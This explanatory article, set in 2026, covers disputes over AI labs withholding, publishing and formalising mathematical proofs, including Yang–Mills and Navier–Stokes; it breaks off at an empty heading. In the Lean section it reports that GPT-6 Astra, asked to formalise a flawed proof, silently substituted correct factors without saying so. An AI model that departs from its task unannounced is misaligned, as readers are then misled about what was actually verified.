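# Mathematicians' fears that OpenAI and Anthropic will control access to AI mathematical discoveries

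## What mathematicians said at the Royal Society in October 2026

In 2026, artificial intelligence models began to settle research mathematics problems that had been open for decades, and in a few cases for more than a century. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and came close to the best high-school competitors only in 2025. The models behind the best-known results belong to two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some are internal models, which the companies have not released to the public.

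Many mathematicians worry about their jobs, and about whether anyone will still understand the subject. Another worry is gatekeeping, the power to decide who can see a new result, understand it, produce more like it, or write it up. A handful of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, may come to hold that power. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hoarding is narrower. It means keeping a known result or its proof from others to gain an advantage, and doesn't include holding a proof back for a few weeks while somebody checks it.

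Several leading mathematicians voiced these fears on October 29, 2026, at the Royal Society in London, the United Kingdom's academy of science. Ben Green and Jon Keating, both of Oxford, convened the meeting. More than 300 people attended, according to the Society's description, which Number 10's blog post *Royal Society Report* (2026) reproduces. Another 700 watched online according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek retelling of a Guardian article, or over 750 according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. Green opened the meeting by saying that a golden age was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. Keating told The Guardian that he and his colleagues had felt almost besieged.

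The programme covered discovery, the checking of proofs, publishing, recognition and the prospects of young researchers. The Observer made control the focus of its report, which Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) retells in Spanish. According to The Observer, three Fields Medal winners attended, though Infobae names only one, Martin Hairer. The medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, is awarded every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

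### The two months before the meeting

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. One of its internal models had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. On September 21 a group of mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) to advise AI companies. OpenAI released 722 papers on October 6, and on October 26, three days before the London meeting, it announced three more results. The first proved a 1991 conjecture about waves. That proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a thin needle needs to turn round. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third, whose proof OpenAI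 withheld, was that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense.

Accounts differ on how many problems the October 6 papers covered. allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* gives "somewhere north of 372" proofs or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified, meaning a computer checked every step. *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku*, in the Czech weekly Respekt, gives 377 new proofs, as does Infobae. None of the three explains the difference, but it is probably because allAfrica's 372 is a minimum, so the figures need not conflict, and because any total that includes partial proofs depends on what one accepts as partial. Respekt's rough division by importance is more useful than the exact count. About a third of the results OpenAI released that day, or roughly 125, prove conjectures that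 mathematicians in every field know, another third matter within a single field, and the rest are minor results or variants.

AGMAI began when OpenAI approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI that they would create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which has nine members. Three of them, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, have won the Fields Medal. The other six are Melanie Matchett Wood, Ravi Vakil, Ulrike Tillmann, Nikhil Srivastava, Camillo De Lellis and François Charles. All nine are unpaid, promise to publish their recommendations, and offer advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from its internal model.

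The group has no decision-making power at any company, and each company remains responsible for its own releases. The group's existence also did not amount to approval. After the October 6 release, according to Infobae, the Institute for Advanced Study said it did not endorse testing the hardest problems on proprietary models that the rest of the field cannot use.

Mathematicians had also protested in September, mainly about other concerns. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reported that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on September 16. They took the models' mathematical ability as a sign of what the same systems might do in cybersecurity or biological weapons, and asked the Society to treat AI as an emergency. Another letter, signed by 25 Fields medalists according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*, objected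 to the way labs announce their solutions. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter's complaint that announcements are rushed, leaving no time to write the solutions up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The speakers The Observer quoted in late October focused instead on who gets to use the machines, and on whose terms.

### What the speakers feared

Martin Bridson is president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint. By the end of November 2026 AI had settled two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann result on November 20. Bridson's objections carry weight largely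 because his institute drew up the list against which the labs now measure themselves, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who thinks the problems unimportant or would rather they stayed open.

His immediate fear was about tools. He asked why the companies should decide who gets access to the most powerful models, and by what criteria. He contrasted them with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a research board with scientific advisers makes that choice. The companies do control access, and the models that produced the October 6 results were closed to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, a large sponsor of mathematical research, to give some researchers access to their models. This reduces the problem for the researchers who get access, but someone still has to choose them.

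Bridson's longer-term fear was that companies would hoard knowledge behind paywalls, until the only way to understand a piece of research was to pay for a chatbot. He thought some secrets were legitimate, such as a technique that could break the encryption protecting internet commerce, and that intellectual property deserved protection. But he called private ownership of fundamental knowledge deeply objectionable.

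Hairer's worry was dependence. He holds posts at EPFL in Lausanne and at Imperial College London, and through AGMAI he advises OpenAI, unpaid. At the meeting he dismissed the most obvious way round the companies, which is to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They do not compete with the most advanced systems, he said, and so one of the main tools of research would come under the control of two American companies. He called this an enormous problem for the community. The gap between open and closed models is a matter of fact that anyone can measure. The rest is a prediction, since it assumes both that the gap will last and that mathematicians will come to need the best models for ordinary work. (His count of two also leaves out Google DeepMind. A third American-owned supplier would give mathematicians more choice, though not much more independence.)

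Early in 2026 Hairer said that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He was then presenting First Proof, an experiment that he and several colleagues had set up to test the models on questions from their own unpublished research. By late October he was worried about mathematicians' dependence on the models, and since he had already publicly doubted their originality, he had little reason to exaggerate their importance.

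Ana Caraiani made the most concrete complaint of the day. She said that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same position. Caraiani is a professor at Imperial College London, whose *Frontiers in Natural Sciences* (2026) lists her as a Royal Society University Research Fellow, and she belongs to an association for "human mathematics". Both claims can be checked against the eligibility rules in force in October 2026, though the one about most countries would take longer to check. If she is right, people were already being excluded by country, regardless of ability, when the others were predicting exclusion.

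Keating, a vice-president of the Royal Society and the meeting's co-organiser, was the most hopeful of the four. He said AI could bring a golden era of mathematics, but that the companies must set out their results in full if mathematicians are to check and learn from them. That condition is almost self-evident, because nobody can check an argument without seeing it. OpenAI had failed to meet it three days earlier with Yang–Mills.

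Other accounts of the day suggest that the mood was mixed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a reprint of an article from The Economist, describes plenty of excitement in the hall alongside criticism of the labs' secrecy. The Observer's four speakers were among more than 300 people in the hall, and there was no vote to measure wider opinion. In July, Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress in Philadelphia, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. Those interviews took place before Navier–Stokes and the October 6 release, so they are weak evidence about opinion in the autumn.

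The meeting produced no joint statement and set no date for further talks with the companies, according to Infobae's account of reporting by The Observer. The Royal Society published a summary note on November 16, but described it as a record of some of the main points, reflecting a range of views. A meeting in the United States one week earlier had gone further. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the recommendations of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, who met on October 22 and 23. They called for curated public repositories of mathematics and for lasting partnerships between academia, industry and government, guided by the mathematics community. Two of their five working groups dealt with open-source tools and with collaboration between universities and AI labs, respectively. The difference is probably due more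 to format than to any deeper split in London, since a full lecture hall can't draft a text in two days the way 32 people in working groups can.

Infobae's account includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic to any of the four speakers. The closest it comes to a company's side is its mention of the pledges to the Simons Foundation fund, which address only the complaint about tools.

### Five things a company can keep to itself

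The speakers' complaints do not all concern the same object, and a company can give up one kind of control while keeping another.

In the clearest case, a company announces that a theorem is true but keeps the proof private, as OpenAI did with the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills. Outsiders then know what the company believes, and perhaps which problem to stop working on, but they cannot examine the proof.

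Publishing a proof does not guarantee that anyone can check it. Specialists may need months or years to check several hundred pages of dense prose, so labs often supply a formalisation, a version of the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean that lets a computer verify every step. But the computer verifies only the code. If the code does not match the written proof, as The Economist reports of Navier–Stokes, readers cannot rely on it to check the paper.

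A proof can also be public and certain while hardly anyone understands it. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that hundreds or thousands of specialists are trying to make sense of it. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds that the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has examined. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results from Alpöge's work at Anthropic. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomial maps. Mathematicians understood the counterexample quickly, and it showed them that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. The second result, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices (square grids of plus and minus ones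 with a special symmetry), with no indication of how it had been achieved. Bridson's paywall would restrict access to explanations that a person can follow, even when the proofs themselves are public.

Access to the model that found a proof is a separate issue from access to the proof. Even if a company published every proof for free, with sound formalisations and clear explanations, mathematicians without the model could read them all and still be unable to produce the next result as quickly. Openness about past results does least to reduce this kind of control. Hairer and Caraiani were talking about it, and so was Bridson when he asked who decides.

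Another concern is who gets to write up the result. Whoever writes the paper decides which ideas to put first and whose earlier work to cite, and normally gets the credit on which academic careers depend. The 722 papers of October 6 listed no authors. Terence Tao, perhaps the most influential mathematician alive, told The Observer some weeks before the meeting that Anthropic, by contrast, pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions. He objected that the company then chooses who writes the paper.

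## Announcing a result but withholding the proof

Mathematicians usually keep a new proof private while they check it for mistakes and perhaps ask a colleague to read it, then post it once they trust it. Keeping it private this way, even for a year, is hoarding only if they do it to gain an advantage, such as a head start on the next theorem.

Outsiders can rarely tell why someone is withholding a proof, but they can see how the delay ends. A delay for checking ends when somebody is satisfied that the proof is correct. An embargo ends at a time known in advance, as when a journal lets reporters read a paper early if they agree to publish nothing before a set hour. A hoarder sets no date, and if he names a condition for release, he is likely to add another once it is met. So it helps to look at what the holder does after the stated reason for waiting has gone.

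In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the advisory group AGMAI recommends that labs release significant results "as soon as possible". The group published the recommendations on September 29, after a survey that drew over 600 replies. It says labs should formalise their proofs where they can, but if that would take unacceptably long, they should publish anyway and state how far the formalisation has got. It does not specify how long is too long. If nobody yet understands a proof, the group recommends that the lab release it first and then help pay for the work of understanding it.

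In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice announced results without showing the proofs. It did so on September 21 for more than 100 problems and on October 26 for Yang–Mills. OpenAI withheld the Yang–Mills proof for longer, and the people responsible gave their reasons, so it is the better test case.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

*AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) recounts how Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills devised their theory in 1953 and 1954. Physicists built the Standard Model of particle physics on it in the 1970s. Its equations describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity, and the predictions match experiment extremely well, which is reason enough for most physicists to trust it.

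Mathematicians want more, because physicists reach those predictions by approximating. One common method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points inside a finite box, where everything is well defined. Nobody had shown that there is a real theory for the grid versions to approximate. Showing this requires shrinking the grid spacing to zero, expanding the box to fill all of space and time, and proving that the grid versions approach a limit that obeys the axioms mathematicians require of a quantum field theory. It also requires ruling out that the limit is a trivial theory, one whose particles never interact. When Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, nobody had managed all this for any interacting theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

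That is the existence part of the Millennium problem. The other part is the mass gap, the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. The prize requires a proof of both, and OpenAI's proof covers only existence.

The two parts also differ in how much earlier work there was to draw on. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a reprint from The Economist, explains that the existence proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten told the magazine that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

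### Who kept the manuscript private

By OpenAI's dates, its models produced a written proof of Yang–Mills existence on September 9, the day after the company published its Navier–Stokes solution. On September 18 they produced another for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, which adds matter to the pure Yang–Mills equations. Because the work was long and complex, OpenAI waited for a Lean version before releasing anything. It finished formalising the pure Yang–Mills proof on October 16 and announced the result on October 26. The public heard nothing for almost seven weeks, most of which OpenAI spent on formalisation.

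OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described its manuscripts as "raw research data". To make sense of them, the company said, it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds and organise groups. For the physics, OpenAI turned to David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, Gross recruited the group's other four members: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe co-founded the Clay institute and helped to write the official problem description.

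Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI left the release of the physics material to this group. A Polish article in Kopalnia Wiedzy, *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, adds that the experts work unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements, and may share the material and publish their own conclusions. There was no embargo either, since nobody had set a date. The five could therefore have posted all 1,147 pages on October 26, but they decided not to.

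Their first explanation, Hindustan Times reported, was that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. A computer had already checked the logic of the Lean version, so the physicists had only to check that the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced. On November 10 they declared themselves satisfied. At about the same time they published the code, around a million lines long, with an assessment of it. They still withheld the manuscript, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

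The proof had now met the committee's stated condition, but the prose version stayed private for roughly two more weeks. During that time, Mint noted that nobody had given a reason. The committee can't have been waiting to finish assessing the manuscript's other two parts, on quantum chromodynamics and a third, more speculative theory, because those assessments were still very incomplete when it released the manuscript in late November.

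The committee released the manuscript because of what it called "a good deal of controversy" over withholding it, but it defended the original decision. Its members said OpenAI had brought them an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for, and they had felt responsible for checking it before distributing it. They compared themselves to the moderators of arXiv, a server for mathematics and physics papers, who look at each submission before it goes up.

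Five well-known physicists might reasonably hesitate to circulate more than a thousand pages they could not vouch for. But the comparison with moderators fails because a moderator holds a paper back before the public has heard of it, and OpenAI had already announced this result. The committee's caution would have protected readers from a false claim only if OpenAI had delayed the announcement as well as the proof.

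### The objection that nobody could answer OpenAI

AGMAI responded to the October announcement by calling for immediate release of the details. This followed from its September recommendation that release come first when a proof's holders do not fully understand it, as was the case here. Witten is one of AGMAI's nine members, so the two people who wrote the official description of the problem sat on groups that gave opposite answers.

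Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of hype in fundamental physics, objected more sharply. He argued that the committee's secrecy helped sustain a misleading claim instead of protecting people from one. OpenAI's description of its own work stood for a month, he said, because the people who knew enough to challenge it had nothing to read. He called the episode a publicity stunt and thought the five should publish everything they had and disband.

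Woit's complaint about timing is easy to test, because the two specific objections he went on to raise both depended on material that the committee had been holding. The first came a day after the committee released the Lean code. The second was about OpenAI's larger claim, that it had also found a "unified completion of the Standard Model". In mid-November Woit could only guess that this meant a theory with no Higgs field, based on SU(5), a larger symmetry that physicists have long considered as a way to unify the forces. When the manuscript appeared, he found that he had guessed correctly. In the Standard Model the Higgs field gives particles such as quarks and electrons their mass, so a theory without one is hard to call a completion of that model. (Woit adds that the simplest SU(5) theory disagrees with experiment even with a Higgs field.) A specialist could raise this objection as soon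 as he could read the manuscript, but for a month no outside specialist had access to it.

### Whether the theorem is the one the Clay problem asks for

Woit's other objection is more technical and concerns whether the theorem is the one that Jaffe and Witten asked for. The computer has checked the proof, so the theorem itself is not in doubt.

The difficulty comes from the method of showing that the grid versions of the theory have a limit, which mathematicians call a compactness argument. For example, the endless sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 never settles down, but it stays between 0 and 1, and a standard theorem guarantees that any sequence within such bounds has a subsequence that does settle. Here one subsequence settles on 0 and another on 1. A compactness argument shows that at least one limit exists, but not that there is only one, and it may give very little information about the limit.

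Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this type. *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* fits his description, though it comes from Head Topics, which is only a news aggregator. According to this article, the paper accompanying the code acknowledges that the proof shows neither a unique limit as the box grows to infinite size nor a mass gap. Jaffe and Witten had foreseen such a proof and wrote, "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part, unless the solver also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap or the axioms. Woit holds that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable, and therefore misled people when it described its theorem as part of the Millennium problem.

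The committee compared the formal statement with the problem and reached the opposite conclusion, judging that the model had met the existence requirement. Jaffe's membership gives that judgement weight, since few people can know better what the exclusion was for. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he doubted that it would change how physicists work. This does not really resolve Woit's objection, because a theorem can be a milestone without satisfying the official wording.

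The disagreement is over how much one has to prove about the limit. On a strict reading, a compactness proof would count as the existence half only after somebody had also proved the mass gap, which would leave very little of existence as a separate achievement. On a looser reading, the two properties are just examples and others might do. Woit's reading is closer to the literal wording, but the committee's is at least possible, and a co-author of the text sits on the committee. People settle this sort of question by looking at the exact statement of the theorem, which outsiders could not do for the first two weeks after the announcement.

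### The results that OpenAI did publish

OpenAI published the models' output for the other two results when it announced them on October 26. OpenAI says the models had found the Kakeya proof on October 18, eight days before it was published.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the more useful comparison, because it too had a group of outside experts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, who had proposed the hypothesis, joined Ryan Williams of MIT, who had refuted some versions of it. They were to explain the disproof in their own words, as the physicists were to do for Yang–Mills. But the raw output was available to everyone on the first day, so readers could start on it immediately or wait for the experts' careful account.

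This greatly weakens the physicists' reason for waiting. On the same day and under much the same arrangement, the same company showed that experts can check and explain an AI proof while the public reads it. It also suggests that the physicists were responsible for the difference, since OpenAI says it took each group's advice on release. A defender of the committee could reply that bad claims are a greater risk in physics, where a long, plausible text may contain nothing of value, whereas a checked proof of a famous conjecture is worth something however badly it reads. That worry is fair for the speculative SU(5) material but much weaker for pure Yang–Mills, where OpenAI had a Lean version before it announced anything.

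The choice looks even stranger given the stakes. According to Engadget, hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If OpenAI had announced that the hypothesis was false but withheld the proof, many researchers would have known that one of their assumptions had failed without being able to see how. Most physicists, by contrast, already took the existence of Yang–Mills theory for granted.

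### A hundred solved problems without the solutions

The September announcement covered far more results. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The company said that its own mathematicians had not expected such speed, and that it had been discussing how to tell the field so that people could prepare and adapt. In a survey of mathematicians soon afterwards, AGMAI wrote that OpenAI had announced the existence of many results "without giving details".

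OpenAI published the proofs on October 6, fifteen days after the announcement and a week after AGMAI issued its recommendations. The release covered far more than the hundred or so problems OpenAI had first mentioned. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company also released Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, and estimates of the computing involved. By OpenAI's estimate, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT on its most powerful setting.

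OpenAI had said it wanted advice on how to release the results, got that advice, and released them a week later, so it was not hoarding them. Why it had to announce them before getting the advice is less clear. Giving the field time to adapt is a decent motive, but a bare announcement gives people very little information about what they should adapt to.

The advisers also worked under some secrecy. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that the members had signed nothing to limit what they could say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". The advisers still pressed for publication, while the five physicists held back even though they had no such requirements.

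AGMAI's remit also doesn't cover the cause of the problem. The group advises on how to release results, but not on how fast OpenAI should pursue its research, according to *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026). As long as the models find proofs faster than anyone can prepare them for readers, OpenAI will have unpublished theorems and will have to decide what to say about them.

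Prompt publication did not satisfy everybody. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, objected two days after the October 6 release that mathematicians had never asked for the work, and called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power. Its objection, which AGMAI shares, was to running a private model on these problems at all, so no release schedule could have met it.

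### What an unseen proof costs other people

A doctoral student who was two years into an open problem on September 21 would have learned that a machine had solved more than 100 such problems, but without the details she could not have known whether hers was one of them. She would have had to choose between continuing work that might be wasted and giving up a problem that might still be open. The wait lasted only fifteen days, but each new announcement of this kind would create the same uncertainty, and a longer wait could ruin someone's thesis.

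People working on Yang–Mills had a different difficulty, since they knew which result OpenAI had but not how the proof went. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Ethan Sussman had been posting their work on the problem publicly, including a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional case. They say that they too have a proof in four dimensions, though it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Rivals could read everything they posted, but OpenAI's announcement gave them no steps of a proof to use, though it may have shown them that the goal was within reach.

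Complete silence also has drawbacks. Between September 9 and October 26, anyone outside OpenAI who worked on Yang–Mills existence may have been duplicating a finished proof without knowing it. An announcement at least warns them. But newspapers report the claim before other researchers can correct it or build on it, and most of the coverage is over by the time specialists can read the proof.

Releasing only the Lean code removes part of this harm. From November 10 outsiders could use the code to see what the theorem was, as Woit did. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code back into readable mathematics and posting the results, so there was little point in keeping the manuscript secret any longer. The manuscript still had value, because a physicist wants to know why a theorem holds. Head Topics, reporting the views of Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist at the University of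 the Witwatersrand, described the proof as offering certainty without clarity.

OpenAI does not appear to have been hoarding the Yang–Mills proof, since it gave the manuscript to five outsiders who were free to publish it. Its mistake was to announce the result on its own schedule while leaving others to decide when to release the proof. If it had waited until the committee was ready, the proof would have come out no later, and other mathematicians would not have been left with a claim they could not check.

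The committee's conduct is harder to classify. It waited for the first two weeks so that it could check the manuscript, though the computer scientists had shown that it could do this in public. The two weeks after November 10 come closer to hoarding than anything else in these cases. The stated reason for waiting no longer applied, and only five people outside OpenAI could use the manuscript. They meant to explain it to everyone else, under an arrangement that gives academic credit to those who write the explanations. Nothing suggests that they withheld it to get that credit, and excessive caution is at least as likely. They also gave up their advantage when colleagues complained. But they had no deadline and no duty to publish, so if nobody had complained they could have kept the manuscript for as long as they liked.

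## Publishing a proof without what others need to check it

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as 166 pages of prose with accompanying Lean code. Mathematicians spent much of the next two months trying to follow the argument, and a team led from Cambridge found that the code and the prose did not match.

In November The Economist made this case as part of a wider criticism of the labs, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted. According to the article, mathematicians complain that the labs' papers are almost impossible to read, that the labs withhold details of new results, that their secrecy makes needless errors more likely and may create an illusion of progress, and that they are not keeping their promises to be more open. All the article's examples come from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about other labs.

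The article gives no example of an unreadable passage, but mathematicians have complained elsewhere about how the papers are written. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) about a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October 6 results. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. That is one reader's view of one paper out of 722, but the complaint is well founded for Navier–Stokes at least. Referees who can't follow a paper have to rely on Lean to check it.

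### What Lean can and cannot check

In Lean, the definitions, the theorem and the proof are all code. To verify a result, an author first defines the objects it concerns, usually by building on Lean's shared library, Mathlib. She then writes the theorem as an exact statement about those objects. Finally, she writes the proof, in which each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. Lean checks every step and rejects the code if one doesn't follow. An author can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry", or add an extra axiom, so a proper check also confirms that she has done neither.

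A successful Lean check establishes the theorem, as stated in the code, more reliably than any human referee could. But Lean checks only the code. A person or another program has to check whether the words in the paper mean the same as the definitions in the code, whether the two theorems are the same, and whether the two proofs have anything in common.

If the definitions differ, the code may prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. If the definitions and theorem match but the proofs differ, the paper's theorem is true, though its written proof may still be wrong.

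### A number that does not exist

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates a faulty definition using only school algebra. A hypothetical textbook author considers the equation x + y = n, where x, y and n are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution. She then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

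No such N exists, because x = n and y = 0 solve the equation for every n. So r doesn't exist either, and the remark doesn't refer to anything.

To write this in Lean, an AI needs a function that returns the smallest member of a set. Lean's sInf does this, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, and sInf returns 0 for the empty set. The set of equations without a solution is empty here, so in the code N = 0 and r = 1. The remark becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, which Lean accepts.

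Lean has made no mistake. The code's definition is valid but differs from the textbook's. Anyone who read "N = 0" with the textbook's definition in mind would conclude that x + y = 0 has no solution, although x = 0 and y = 0 is one. A careful reader would spot the problem in seven lines of code, but few people would in a million lines.

Something similar happened on a large scale in the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were done, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful.

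The written proof can also be wrong when the theorem is right. To show this, the three mathematicians wrote a deliberately bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Their proof squared the wrong factor, giving (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write that argument in Lean. It returned code that compiled but used the correct factors, without mentioning the change.

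A student might be grateful for the correction, but anyone who received the bad proof along with the good code would have thought that a computer had approved both. The usual procedure encourages this kind of mismatch. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and the only test is whether the code proves the theorem, so when the written proof is wrong, the AI can pass only by departing from it.

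### How the Navier–Stokes code differs from the paper

OpenAI's paper shows that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. To compare the paper with the code, Bastounis and colleagues took numbered estimates from the paper, looked for the closest theorem in a fixed version of OpenAI's repository, and translated that theorem's assumptions and conclusion back into ordinary notation. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages they examined most closely. It reported the same kind of mismatch both times, taking a little over three minutes for each. One mismatch matters much more than the other.

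In one passage, the paper solves an equation for an unknown function φ in terms of a known function F, and bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The code uses the first m + 5, so its result is strictly weaker.

Both versions split F into waves of different frequencies k and add up their contributions. Solving for φ can multiply each wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4), so the terms in the sum shrink like 1/|k|³. The sum runs over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, where terms that shrink faster than 1/|k|² have a finite total, so four extra derivatives are enough. The code uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

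Both the paper's version and the code's therefore look sound. F has derivatives of every order, so its fifth derivative always exists. The mismatch is probably harmless, but a reader can't cite the code as proof of the paper's line.

The other passage is part of an argument that two solutions of a problem must have the same velocity. The argument requires a bound on a term that involves the difference between the two pressures. The paper's bound depends only on a measure of how large the difference in velocity is within a region. The bound in the code also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and it can't be turned into the paper's bound.

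The arguments also differ here. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The code instead uses an easier case of that theorem and a standard inequality that introduces an extra derivative, which causes the steepness. The code's result is stronger in one respect, because its estimate holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. The AI probably avoided the full theorem for convenience, since it would have needed a Lean proof of the theorem before citing it in Lean.

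Lean has therefore not checked the paper's version of this step. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the step is wrong, or whether the proof as a whole is correct. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper. They found the comparison slow and delicate, and they expect more mismatches in both this paper and a companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

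Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, still thinks the result stands. He told The Economist that the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. His team's findings are consistent with this, since both mismatches concern intermediate steps, and different steps can prove the same theorem.

OpenAI told the magazine that its models may have come up with two proofs. That is quite plausible, but it concedes the main point, because Lean would then have checked only the proof that hardly anybody will read. OpenAI can fairly say that it promised, in its repository, only formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not follow the paper's arguments. But it said only that two proofs were possible, which suggests that nobody at the company had compared the paper with the code.

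The study also claims, more generally, that faithful translation into Lean is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. The argument uses the textbook example with more complicated equations in place of x + y = n. To know whether the definition of N makes sense, a translator would have to know whether some equation in an infinite list has no solution, and no program can settle that in every case. This rules out a program that faithfully translates every possible text, but it is no reason to think that nobody can match a particular paper to its code. GPT-6 Astra's quick answers suggest that AI could do some of that work, at least when somebody tells it where to look.

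OpenAI had published both the paper and the code, so Hansen's team could find the mismatches within a month. The problem was that nobody had compared the two before publication. The study therefore doesn't quite show that secrecy leads to errors, which is what The Economist cited it for. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, put the complaint better at the Royal Society meeting when he said the labs were doing only one part of the job.

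The October 6 release is stronger evidence of carelessness. Information Age reported that within days OpenAI had retracted three of the papers over an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. These papers were also public. It is reasonable to infer that similar mistakes would last longer in papers nobody could see, but none of these cases tests that inference.

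### What OpenAI disclosed on October 6

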